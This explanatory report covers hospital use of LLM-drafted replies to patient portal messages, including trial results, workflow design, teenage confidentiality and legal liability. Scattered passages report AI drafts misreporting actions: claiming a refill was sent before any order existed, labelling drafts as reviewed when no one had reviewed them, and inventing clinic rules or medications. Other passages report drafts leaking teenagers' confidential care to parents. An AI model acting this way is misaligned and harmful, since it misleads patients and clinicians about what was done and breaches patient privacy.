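In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of AI-drafted hospital documents that measured both time and quality. They ran it in the ophthalmology department of Kyoto University Hospital in February and March 2025. Of the 21 physicians randomised, 17 took part. Each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. Eight edited drafts in which Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, had filled in a template from the patient's record. The other nine used the same templates without the model.

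Physicians with drafts finished the discharge summaries about 59 seconds faster than unaided physicians, who took around seven and a half minutes. Physicians with drafts took about 53 seconds longer on the referral letters, which unaided physicians wrote in just under three minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant, and for each patient the two almost cancel out. Participants always wrote the summary first, so unaided physicians probably found the letter quick to write because they had just worked through the case, while those with drafts had a second text to check.

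Specialists who didn't know how each document had been written rated the edited drafts higher than the physicians' unaided work in most respects. The unedited drafts were the fastest to produce but had the lowest quality, so the physicians' editing time seems to have been well spent. The trial was small, though, and the department that ran it had helped develop the drafting tool.

*Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals* describes a simulation with larger savings. Barak-Corren and colleagues asked ten emergency physicians to review documents that GPT-4 had written about simulated children, including handover notes and letters to families. For complex cases, the drafts cut the time by up to 43% and the effort by 33%. Savings of this size are plausible for long documents, which take more typing and mostly repeat what is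 already in the record. But these figures are the best case from a small simulation, and an emergency physician discharging a real child would have to check the drafts more carefully.

### Relief without saved time

The Stanford clinicians reported a large fall in burden even though they saved no time. Of the 162 clinicians, 73 completed surveys both before and after the pilot. Their average task load score, which combines ratings of how demanding the work feels, fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100. Work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4.

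Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. One clinician said the drafts helped with "translation", the work of turning medical understanding into language for patients, which they hadn't realised they were doing. Clinicians also believed they were saving time, and 12 of the 13 free-text comments about time were positive. The eight clinical pharmacists used drafts the most (44% of replies for which one was available) and were the most likely to recommend the tool, yet their replies took an average of 54 seconds longer during the pilot. With so few pharmacists, the increase may be due to chance, but they evidently didn't value the tool for its speed.

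The drafts probably did not cause all of this relief. The pilot had no control group, and Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and the knowledge of being studied may have improved the scores. The gastroenterology results call for particular caution. The 58 physicians and advanced practice providers there used an average of 1.1 drafts each in five weeks, yet task load among the 21 who answered the surveys fell from 65 to 48, a larger drop than the overall average. Even if those 21 had used all of the group's drafts, they would have averaged about three each, which could hardly have made their inboxes that much less demanding.

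Garcia and colleagues point out that burnout is associated with clinicians leaving their jobs and cutting their clinical hours. If some of the relief is real, a hospital could therefore gain from a tool that makes the inbox more bearable, even if it saves no time. AI scribes, which write visit notes from recorded consultations, show a similar pattern. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with usual documentation and found mixed effects on time but some improvement in measures related to burnout. The scribes still made clinically significant errors.

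A hospital that buys drafting for this reason should recognize that it is buying relief for clinicians rather than extra time. Managers who assume that drafts free up time might add appointments or cut the staff who answer messages, leaving clinicians with more work and no extra time to do it. The benefit also depends on which work the draft removes. A draft that supplies a kind way to phrase a refusal seems harmless, but one that also spares the clinician from working out what the patient needs makes the review less thorough.

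### Time saved by reading less

Careful review could use up most of the time a draft saves. Suppose a physician needs 70 seconds to write a reply. Reading a 100-word draft takes about 25 seconds at a normal pace, and light editing might take another 20. The physician could easily spend the remaining 25 seconds checking the draft against the medication list and latest results. Someone who skips the chart and skims the draft would save much more time.

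The UC San Diego physicians spent a median of about five extra seconds reading before they began a reply. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that the physicians might have been checking drafts for fabrications. But five seconds is enough to read only about 20 words, so the physicians must have done most of the checking after they clicked "Start with Draft", when the software counted it as writing time, or not done it at all. The time stamps can't show which of these happened.

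None of the live studies described here measured both the time clinicians spent and the errors in the replies they sent. If clinicians at some hospital become much faster, it will therefore be unclear whether the drafts have improved or the reviewers have stopped checking. This uncertainty will matter more as models improve. In the Mayo comparison, clinicians thought drafts from the hospital's own systems would need much less editing than Epic's. Cao and colleagues didn't time any editing, but drafts like these would probably be quicker to send. Busy clinicians would also have more reason to trust them, including the one with the invented medication.

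## How must drafting fit into a hospital's existing processes?

An accurate, kind reply can still be the wrong response, because many patients who write to a clinic need someone to act. A patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets needs a prescription, someone with a new lump needs an appointment, and someone whose test result is overdue may need a nurse to ring the laboratory.

A clinician who writes a reply unaided will typically place an order before telling the patient about it, but an AI draft can mention the order before anyone has placed it. If a draft reads "I've sent your refill to the pharmacy" and a nurse sends it without placing the order, the patient may not find out until they go to collect the tablets. The nurse could not tell from the wording that the order was missing. Hospitals could have the software leave such sentences out until the order exists, or open the order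 form next to the draft.

Most of the tools researchers have studied only write text. Hu and colleagues describe a GPT-4 system for cancer patients that clinicians criticised for this limitation. Vendors are now adding AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks as well as write text. In 2026 Epic presented Agent Factory, which lets hospitals build agents without coding, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up*. An agent could in principle prepare a refill for a nurse to approve together with the reply. That would help more than a reply alone, but a careless approval would have worse consequences.

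Routing a message to the right person may be as useful as drafting the answer, though none of the studies described here compares the two. Guo and colleagues cite a live deployment in which automatic routing of patients' messages shortened response times and reduced the number of staff interactions.

### Which messages get a draft

When software sorts messages before drafting replies, hospitals should check the sorting separately from the drafts, because sorting errors carry through to the drafts. In the Stanford pilot, GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each message into one of four types and GPT-4 then wrote the draft. According to Garcia and colleagues, Epic chose the weaker model for sorting to save money and computing power. If the sorter files a question about a blood test under "general", the drafting model gets the wrong instructions and may not get the test results.

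People can sort patient messages by type consistently. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (Kaur, Budko and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently sorted 85 messages from Vanderbilt University Medical Center into six types, and their agreement was almost perfect. A hospital could use a similar set, labelled by its own staff, to test the software.

Some messages are better without a draft. Stanford excluded messages with attachments, which makes sense because a model that can't see a photograph of a rash can't respond to what it shows. Hospitals can also exclude thank-you notes and other messages that won't get a reply, and types of message that they answer by telephone as a matter of policy.

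Stanford also excluded messages in languages other than English, which avoids a serious problem with review. A clinician who doesn't read Vietnamese can't check a draft reply in Vietnamese. They could review an English draft and have it translated, but then someone who reads both languages has to check the translation. The Groningen study, in which GPT-4 wrote its drafts in Dutch, offers little reassurance on this point because the clinicians were reading their own language.

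Guo and colleagues found that patients with limited English already use portal messaging less. If drafts lead to faster or fuller replies, excluding these messages would deny those patients the benefit, and a hospital would not notice unless it compared replies by language. Drafts in English can also be hard to read for patients whose second language is English. In the NYU physicians' study, GPT-4's replies were longer and more linguistically complex than those of staff.

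### Who opens the draft

Several people may handle a message before a physician sees it. A medical assistant might deal with the paperwork and a nurse might answer what they can, leaving the rest for the physician. A draft that helps one of them can be useless to another.

English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, studied AI-drafted replies at UCHealth, a large health system in Colorado. Between September 2023 and March 2024, GPT-4 wrote drafts inside Epic's software for staff in six primary care and three specialty clinics. Staff used 2,596 of the 21,323 drafts (12%). That percentage is a share of all drafts, including any for messages that nobody answered, so it can't be compared directly with Stanford's 20%.

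Nurses liked the tool far more than medical assistants or clinicians (physicians and advanced practice providers) did. Its net promoter score, the percentage of people who would strongly recommend it minus the percentage who would not, was 58 among nurses, −29 among medical assistants and −43 among clinicians. Eleven of the 12 nurses agreed that they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of the 43 clinicians. Only five clinicians agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits.

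English and colleagues suggest that each group sees different messages. Physicians tend to get the complicated ones, which are harder for the model, and medical assistants may regard anything clinical as outside their role. Nurses don't always like drafts, though. At Stanford, primary care nurses used the draft for 11% of the replies that had one and scored the tool −60, while gastroenterology nurses used it for 29% and scored the tool 50. These groups had only four and ten nurses, respectively, so the clinic's mix of messages could easily matter more than the profession.

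Nine of the 12 UCHealth nurses agreed that the tool let them handle more messages without forwarding them. If they are right, this may be the largest time saving that drafting offers. At the pace of the UC San Diego physicians, a nurse who resolves a message that would have gone to a physician saves the physician about a minute and a half. In the 13-specialty pilot, it took about 30 replies for drafts to save clinicians that much time.

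It could also be a new risk, because a nurse with a fluent draft might answer a question that they would otherwise have rightly passed on. Eight of the 12 nurses thought that there was minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of the 43 clinicians. Nobody checked whether nurses should have passed on any of the messages they kept. A hospital could find out by having physicians review a sample.

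The model usually drafts a reply before anyone knows who will answer the patient. English and colleagues suggest that the model may need to recognise whether a medical assistant, nurse or physician will receive the message, and write accordingly. A draft for a medical assistant might be a short acknowledgement with no clinical advice.

A draft can also go out of date as the message moves between staff. For example, a nurse might call a patient with a cough, learn that they now have a fever, add a note and forward the message to the physician. If the physician still sees the original draft, it will address the cough but not the fever. The software should either write a new draft from the whole thread or remove the old one. Kaur and colleagues also recommend giving models the message thread, along with chart content and the patient's preferences.

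### What the model receives from the chart

At Stanford, the prompt included the last clinic note and structured data such as the patient's age and allergies. UCHealth's staff revised their prompts during the study and added the assessment and plan from the last note by the clinician who would receive the message. In the assessment and plan, the clinician records what they think is wrong and what they intend to do.

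English and colleagues report that this change made some drafts useful. In one example, a patient asked what to do about "knuckle swallow in the morning". The draft correctly took this to mean swelling, connected it with the rheumatoid arthritis in the last note, and suggested gentle hand exercises and a warm compress. However, the evidence for the improvement is a handful of examples and staff comments, and the researchers did not report how often staff used drafts before and after the change.

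The model can also mistake a recommendation in the plan for something the patient has already done. Another patient wrote that their hot flashes had subsided. The last note had suggested a plant-based diet, and the draft encouraged the patient to "continue" with it, although the patient had not mentioned trying it.

Sometimes a draft is unsuitable because the model doesn't have access to the clinic's specialty. When a patient described a thin yellowish liquid trickling from one nostril, the draft raised the possibility of a leak of the fluid that surrounds the brain. English and colleagues thought this might suit a neurosurgery clinic but wasn't relevant in the clinic that received it. At UC Irvine, where all specialties shared one prompt, primary care staff used drafts more than specialists did, according to a conference poster, *InBasket Utilization for Primary and Subspecialty Providers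 with Generative AI Implementation*. Adding the clinic's name to the prompt takes little effort, so hospitals should do that before trying anything more elaborate.

Revising prompts improves how clinicians judge the drafts. At Sutter Health in California, Yan, Knapp and Leong (2024) revised a GPT-4 prompt three times in response to comments from physicians and patient advisers. In a set of 200 messages, the share of drafts that physicians found acceptable, either to send or to edit, rose from 62% to 84%. Sutter then gave the tool to 69 primary care clinicians. Of the 40 who answered a survey, 72% believed it could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought it could cut their inbox time.

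Improving drafts doesn't necessarily make clinicians use them more. Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers in responding*, describe a more technical attempt to improve drafts at UW Health in Wisconsin. The team had ChatGPT reword the clinicians' prompt 20 times and kept the five versions that were most predictable to a model. They added example replies and chose the version whose output most closely matched a set of reference answers. Thumbs-down ratings then fell from 12.0% of drafts to 8.2%. Use didn't rise, and after adjusting for differences between physicians, the researchers found that it had fallen slightly.

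The two studies are compatible because physicians at Sutter were judging whether a draft was good enough, while those at UW Health were deciding whether to bother with it. Afshar and colleagues suspect that the UW Health physicians made up their minds about the drafts during the first four months and didn't look again when the drafts improved. That is a good reason to revise the prompt with a few volunteers, as Sutter did, before showing drafts to everyone.

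### Parents, carers and teenagers

The person writing may not be the patient. This matters most for teenagers, because US states let them consent on their own to some care, such as contraception or treatment for sexually transmitted infections, and keep it private from their parents.

In the simulated study by Gabriel Tse and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 twice disclosed confidential information to a parent or other carer. The study used 300 messages from Stanford's children's health system. Parents or other carers wrote 71% of them, and the researchers could not tell from the content who wrote another 17%, according to Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024). The model had each patient's problem list, medications and laboratory results. Two disclosures are a small share, but Tse pointed out that health systems handle thousands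 of messages a week. At the same rate, 1,000 messages about teenagers would produce about seven disclosures, though the true rate could be several times higher or lower because the estimate rests on two cases.

Hospitals can't rely on the account to identify the writer. Many portals give parents a separate "proxy" account with a limited view of the teenager's record, but parents often use the teenager's login instead. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* (Ip, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analysed 25,642 messages from 3,429 teenagers' accounts at three US children's hospitals and estimated that parents or guardians had used 64% to 76% of the accounts, depending on the hospital. At each hospital, at most a tenth of the accounts had a registered proxy account. Stanford's pilot excluded messages from proxies, but a filter based on account type would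 not catch a mother writing from her son's account.

Software can do much better if it looks for the writer's identity in the text. In *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to identify who wrote each of 2,088 messages from teenagers' accounts. It recognised 98% of those from parents or guardians and 89% of those from the teenagers themselves, and it did as well when it also had to draft a reply. In Tse's study, GPT-4 recognised 76% of proxies' messages. The explicit instruction may explain part of the improvement, but the two studies also used different messages. Even with the instruction, GPT-4 missed about 26 of the 1,500 messages from parents or guardians.

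It is safer to keep confidential information out of the prompt for every teenage patient, so that the draft can't reveal it. Medications and test results are fairly easy to leave out, but a clinic note may mention contraception in the middle of a paragraph about acne. Hospitals that include the last note in their prompts, as UCHealth and Stanford did, should probably leave it out for teenagers. Drafts for these patients will then be vaguer, and clinicians will have to write more of the replies themselves.

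Adults have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Ip and colleagues cite an estimate that close to half of the portal accounts of adults with diabetes contain messages from someone else, presumably often a spouse or adult child. Many patients are happy with this, but the clinician can't assume so, and a draft with instructions addressed to the patient as "you" may be read by their daughter instead.

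### Local rules

A model that hasn't been given a clinic's rules will tend to make up plausible ones. When a UCHealth patient wanted to send their clinician a holiday gift basket, the draft reply was a polite refusal saying that a health care provider "cannot accept personal gifts". English and colleagues note that the American Medical Association's code of ethics allows gifts in limited circumstances. Sending that draft would have done no harm, but an invented rule about how many days' notice a refill needs is more serious.

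Clinics therefore have to write these rules down for the model, including opening hours, how to get a refill, which problems need a visit, and whom to call at night. Many clinics have never had to do this because their front-desk staff know the rules. Each rule also needs someone to update it in the prompt when the clinic changes it. If a clinic stops offering Saturday appointments and nobody updates the prompt, every draft about weekend care will repeat the same error. Where the prompt contains no rule, the model should leave a gap for staff to fill, as Emory's does for explanations of symptoms.

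Instructions that are correct when drafted can be wrong by the time they are sent. A draft from Friday morning might invite the patient to call the clinic if the pain gets worse, but if a physician sends it at 7 p.m., there may be nobody to answer until Monday. Software could insert contact instructions when the clinician presses send instead of when the patient's message arrives.

Emergency advice needs the most care. Some instructions to models are too general to help much. The prompt that Kaur and colleagues used, for example, told GPT-3.5 to ask the patient to come in if the situation was very urgent, which is the wrong advice for someone who should call an ambulance. A hospital could instead have its clinicians approve a few fixed sentences, with the right telephone numbers, and have the software insert them word for word so that the model can't soften them. A person or other software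 would still have to decide which messages need them.

### What the hospital records

The sent reply belongs in the patient's record, but the draft probably belongs in a separate log that authorised staff can search, along with the chart data in the prompt and the versions of the prompt and model. If a hospital deletes drafts, it can't find out later whether a mistake came from the model or from the clinician who edited the draft. If it files them in the chart, a draft that wrongly lists a medication could mislead a colleague, or another AI system that reads the chart.

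Hospitals can't rely on getting the same draft if they generate it again. At UW Health, Epic had set GPT-4 to a "temperature" of 1, which allows the same patient message to produce differently worded drafts on different runs.

The log should also record what happened to each draft. UW Health compared 7,605 drafts with the replies that physicians sent, but it put heavily rewritten drafts in the same category as unused ones, and together they made up 91% of the total. Other figures from Afshar and colleagues allow a rough separation of the two. Physicians used 1,327 drafts, but only 704 of all the drafts closely or fairly closely resembled the final reply, so physicians must have substantially rewritten at least 623 of the drafts they used, or nearly half. The hospital could have seen this directly if it had recorded "ignored", "opened and discarded" and "edited" separately.

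Guo and colleagues explain that the US Medicare agency has billing codes for portal messages that involve medical decision-making and take more than five minutes of a clinician's time over seven days. A clinic that bills for an AI-drafted reply should be able to show from its records that the clinician spent that time and made the decision.

### Training staff

Most hospitals have given staff little training. Stanford sent emails and gave short presentations at clinicians' meetings before its pilot. Emory is stricter, requiring a quiz and a signed statement. Besides how to use the tool, clinicians need to know what information the model lacks, such as a photograph, yesterday's phone call or a note by another department. They also need to know which messages to answer by telephone and which staff may answer which messages.

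It is unclear whether training changes what people do with drafts. Use of drafts at UW Health doubled in the later period, but the hospital had both added nurses to the pilot and given further instruction, and their effects can't be separated. Given how nurses at UCHealth felt about drafts, the added nurses may account for most of the rise. Training should aim to make reviewers vigilant rather than to increase use, but a hospital shouldn't count on a one-hour course to do that, since 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians in the Pakistan trial from bad advice.

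Patients and families need some instruction too. Ip and colleagues recommend that hospitals assign staff to help teenagers and parents set up separate accounts, partly because receptionists sometimes give a parent the teenager's login by mistake. Separate accounts would make every later step more reliable, including the filter that keeps proxies' messages away from the model.

### Whose software, and whose model

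Most hospitals use the drafting tool built into their EHR. It puts the draft where staff already work, fetches chart data automatically and records what staff click. Using the built-in tool also makes privacy simpler. Afshar and colleagues report that at UW Health, GPT-4 processed messages inside Epic's secure environment, and OpenAI did not store them, train on them or have people read them.

The hospital gives up a good deal of control in return. UW Health could not change the model settings Epic had chosen, including the temperature and maximum draft length. It could also use only one system-wide prompt, although Afshar and colleagues thought that each specialty might need its own. Hospitals now have more options, and Emory, for example, has 16 message categories. But a new model can still change the drafts overnight, as GPT-5.1 did at Emory.

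A hospital can instead build its own system, as the Mayo Clinic did for the comparison described earlier. Mayo's drafts received much better ratings than Epic's. A hospital with its own system can search the whole record, write its own instructions and decide when to change models, but it has to employ people who can maintain the system and connect it to the EHR. Data may still leave the hospital, because the system can rely on an outside company's model. Mayo's systems used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a hospital doing the same needs a contract with the model's supplier. It can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, though it may then be limited to smaller ones like the three in the Dartmouth study. Storing the model also lets the hospital control when it changes, whereas an outside company can withdraw an old version.

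On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect its general assistant, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to Epic, with UCSF Health in San Francisco as a pilot partner. Clinicians can ask, for example, what has changed since a patient's last visit and get an answer with references to the supporting chart entries (OpenAI, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). UCSF will test whether its version, ChartGPT, makes chart review faster and easier, with attention to accuracy and safety.

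This tool is for reading charts, and the evidence for it should not be applied to drafted replies. OpenAI reports that physicians judged responses safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings covering 27 uses, such as reviewing medications and preparing for a visit. In the other ratings, about 39, they did not. The physicians were working with OpenAI, and a mistake in a chart summary reaches a clinician first, whereas a mistake in a drafted reply can be sent to the patient with one click.

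The Epic connection is also read-only, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. A clinician could still ask ChatGPT to write a reply and paste it into the portal. The EHR would then treat the text as if the clinician had typed it. It would keep no record of the draft, the patient would see no label, and the hospital could not count how often this happens. A hospital that connects a general assistant should decide whether staff may use it for replies, and tell them what it decides.

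England's National Health Service (NHS) tried Microsoft 365 Copilot with more than 30,000 staff in 2025. Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and Teams, so a secretary could use it to draft a clinic letter. It uses the emails and documents that the secretary can open in Microsoft's software, so someone ordinarily has to copy in the relevant parts of the patient's record. They may copy the wrong patient's results or leave out the latest ones, and the clinician who signs the letter won't see what information the model was given. The trial covered office work in general, so any time it saved is weak evidence that Copilot would save time on letters to patients.

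US health-privacy law requires any outside company that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital to sign a contract called a business associate agreement. OpenAI offers one for ChatGPT for Healthcare, along with role-based access controls and logs of user activity. In February 2026, UCSF announced a version of ChatGPT for its whole community with privacy safeguards for patient data (*Open AI's ChatGPT Enterprise*). An approved tool gives staff less reason to paste a patient's message into a personal account, which no such contract covers.

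The contract should also cover changes to the model. A hospital using its EHR vendor's tool can ask for advance notice of a new model, early access so that staff can repeat their checks before it goes live, and the right to keep the old model for a while if the new drafts are worse.

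## Who is responsible when a message is wrong?

Suppose a mother writes to her clinic on Friday afternoon that her nine-year-old son has been vomiting since the morning, is very thirsty and keeps going to the toilet. The AI drafts a reply attributing this to a stomach bug, recommending rest and small sips of water, and offering an appointment on Monday. A physician with 40 other messages waiting approves it after eight seconds. By Saturday night the boy is in intensive care with diabetic ketoacidosis. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 15 of the 20 physicians missed a similar planted error.

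As of late 2026, no published court decision or settlement seems to involve a message that an LLM drafted and a clinician approved, though there may be confidential settlements. Lawyers have to reason from the general law of negligence and from cases about other software. Under that reasoning, responsibility in the US falls mainly on the physician and the hospital. Vendors are better protected there than in the European Union, where new product liability rules apply from December 9, 2026.

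### What the family would have to prove

A malpractice claim in the US or Britain usually rests on negligence. The family would have to prove that the physician owed the boy a duty of care, that the reply fell below the standard of care, and that this caused him harm. The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably careful clinician in the same field would have done in the same situation.

Using AI doesn't change these requirements. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts) says a claim over an AI-written visit note can succeed only if the AI makes a clinically significant error, the physician fails to correct it, the resulting note falls below the standard of care, and the error harms the patient. The same conditions apply to a message, but a message goes straight to the patient, so colleagues have fewer chances to notice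 the mistake.

The boy's family would have a strong case that the reply fell below the standard of care. Vomiting, great thirst and frequent urination together are a well-known warning sign of diabetes in a child, and a careful clinician would have arranged a blood sugar test that day. Causation could be harder to prove, because a better reply might have changed little if he was already so ill on Friday afternoon that he would have needed intensive care anyway.

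The physician could argue that even a competent physician could miss the signs, since most physicians in the simulation made the same mistake. That probably wouldn't be enough, because a common error can still be careless. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the clinician did, and that opinion has to stand up to logical analysis. Few experts would defend leaving this child untested until Monday.

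The EHR's time stamps could also count against the physician. If the mother's message and the draft came to 200 words, reading both would take about 50 seconds at a normal pace. Time stamps only eight seconds apart would be good evidence that the physician hadn't read them properly.

Clinicians could also face legal risk for overruling a draft that was right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated trials in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. Jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when an AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, and 78.7% of the time when it had flagged a missed lung cancer. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

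Something similar could happen with messages. Suppose the model had written "Please have him seen today" and the physician had replaced it with an offer of a Monday appointment. A hospital that logs its drafts would still have the deleted sentence, and a jury might find it damning. Clinicians who worry about this may leave in every warning the model suggests. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the mock-jury research, similarly worries that radiologists will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves.

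A clinician who ignores drafts altogether faces little legal risk at the moment. Not using AI becomes a breach of duty only if its use is common enough to be part of the standard of care, according to Physicians Practice (2026), but in most of the live studies clinicians wrote most of their replies without the draft.

### What the hospital owes

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If a nurse employed by the clinic had approved the reply, the family could claim against the clinic. In the US, many physicians work for separate medical groups, so the family might have to sue the group instead, or show that the physician appeared to be acting for the hospital.

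A hospital can also be negligent in its own right, for example by choosing a poor tool or supervising it badly. The boy's family could ask whether the hospital had tested drafts about children's symptoms, whether it had learned of earlier mistakes and kept the tool running, and how much time it gave the physician to clear 41 messages. They could also ask for the prompt. A hospital that tells the model to leave out precautionary emergency advice, as Emory does unless another instruction asks for it, has made a clinical decision that affects thousands of drafts. (Emory's rule about telephoning such patients should catch many of these cases.)

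Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, advise hospitals to assess the liability risk of each tool separately and to monitor the riskier ones more closely. According to Stanford Medicine, they analysed more than 800 tort cases (lawsuits over civil wrongs such as negligence) because few court decisions had involved AI. Their framework considers how likely the tool is to make mistakes, how likely people are to catch them, how serious the harm could be, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation.

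Judged this way, a tool is low-risk if it drafts replies about parking or forms, but not if it drafts replies about new symptoms. The evidence that reviewers miss many errors makes this difference larger, because a hospital that knows about it can't reasonably rely as much on clinician review to make symptom drafts safe. A family's lawyer could cite the published studies to show that the hospital should have known that reviewers miss many errors.

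### What the vendor owes

The vendor wrote the software and chose the model, but its contract with the hospital probably puts most of the risk on the hospital and its clinicians. A lawyer interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) said many contracts require a physician to sign off on the AI's output and include broad disclaimers of liability.

Contracts may also contain an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose the boy's family settles for $2 million, and the vendor's share is $600,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it repays that $600,000 and bears the whole cost. If the vendor has indemnified the hospital for errors in the software, the vendor could have to reimburse the hospital instead. The family isn't a party to the contract, so the clause doesn't stop them suing the vendor, but it determines who finally pays. ArentFox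 Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* recommends that these clauses also address privacy breaches, algorithmic bias and failures to comply with regulations.

The closest court case is probably *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Supreme Court of Alabama decided in 2023. In August 2015, Joshua Sampson visited a clinic that used HeartWise's software to screen for heart abnormalities. The software labelled each test result normal or abnormal according to fixed protocols. After Sampson died, his widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and two doctors, among others. According to FindLaw, a HeartWise witness testified that the company did not exercise "any sort of clinical judgment" for the clinic's patients. HeartWise escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim,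 2026).

A drafting vendor could make the same argument and add that nothing reaches the patient until a clinician presses send. But HeartWise's software applied fixed rules to test results, while a drafting model writes advice in the clinician's voice. At UC San Diego, the software added a notice that a named person had reviewed the draft when no one had yet done so. A court might not accept that a vendor whose software does this leaves everything to the clinician.

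The family could also argue that the software was a defective product. In most US states, they would have to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. JD Supra's *Leveraging Risk Management Frameworks* quotes legal scholars who think this is difficult with AI, because a patient can propose better training data or testing but may struggle to show that it would have prevented the injury. This may be easier to show for drafting tools than for most AI, because the family could run the mother's message with a different prompt and show that the model now recommends urgent care. They would need to repeat the test many times, since drafts vary from run to run.

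Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects the parties to blame each other in court and then argue over who indemnifies whom. Patients may also struggle to get information about how the product works. Michelle Mello, quoted in the same article, is more optimistic and thinks courts are well equipped to settle these questions.

Vendors lose their best defence when no clinician is involved. In July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported a suit accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Even if it succeeds, the suit will have little bearing on drafted replies, because the man got his advice directly from ChatGPT. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis told Bettelheim that US courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do, but that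 who is responsible varies by case.

A clinician who pastes a patient's message into a personal ChatGPT account is in the weakest position. OpenAI's consumer terms put any use of the output at the user's sole risk, according to *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, and the hospital could argue that it never approved the tool.

### When drafting software is a medical device

Makers of medical devices usually have to give a regulator evidence that their product is safe and report serious incidents. Whether drafting software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do.

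In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes purely administrative software, so a tool that drafts replies about appointments isn't a device. It also excludes clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide about care, if the software meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
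- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't mainly rely on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) highlights the problem of clinicians deferring to software. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), under a new policy the FDA does not plan to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it doesn't define. The policy matters for drafting because a draft nearly always gives one answer. But a draft that calls the boy's illness a stomach bug is wrong because there was another option, so the policy seems a poor fit for replies about new symptoms.

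Drafts may also fail the fourth criterion, because the physician could check the draft against the mother's message but might not be able to see which parts of the chart the model had received. Links to the chart, which also help physicians catch fabrications, would help with this. A vendor could argue that a draft is only suggested wording that the physician can ignore, but that argument is weaker for dosing advice than for a polite acknowledgement. The exemption covers recommendations to professionals, so it may not cover clinical advice that software sends straight to patients.

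All this is an interpretation of guidance that wasn't written with drafted messages in mind. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. The FDA is now considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants it to keep its current approach.

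EU law is broader in one respect, because the Medical Device Regulation generally places software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by an independent body. A tool that only stores or passes on messages is not a device. A tool that drafts answers to clinical questions could be one, but if the vendor says it is intended only for writing, the regulator would have to look at what the tool actually does.

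The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment. The system's provider must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, and a hospital using the system must assign competent people to oversee it. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028.

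Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also looks at the intended purpose. In 2023 it said that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a device if its developer doesn't claim a medical use, but that one adapted for medical purposes probably is. In the nearest NHS guidance, which covers AI scribes, NHS England (2025) told hospitals that scribes that summarise consultations need at least class I device status, the lowest level. A drafting tool that summarises a chart and gives advice does at least as much, so a British hospital should ask its vendor for the device registration or a written explanation of why it has none.

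### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), and they have little room to deviate from it. For the first time, strict liability explicitly covers software, whether standalone or part of a service (Wolf Theiss, *Software, digital products and AI*). The directive therefore covers drafting software in an EHR, whether or not that software is a medical device.

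The boy's parents would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that the vendor was negligent. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* expects this to help patients with claims about AI devices. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which makes the product rules more important.

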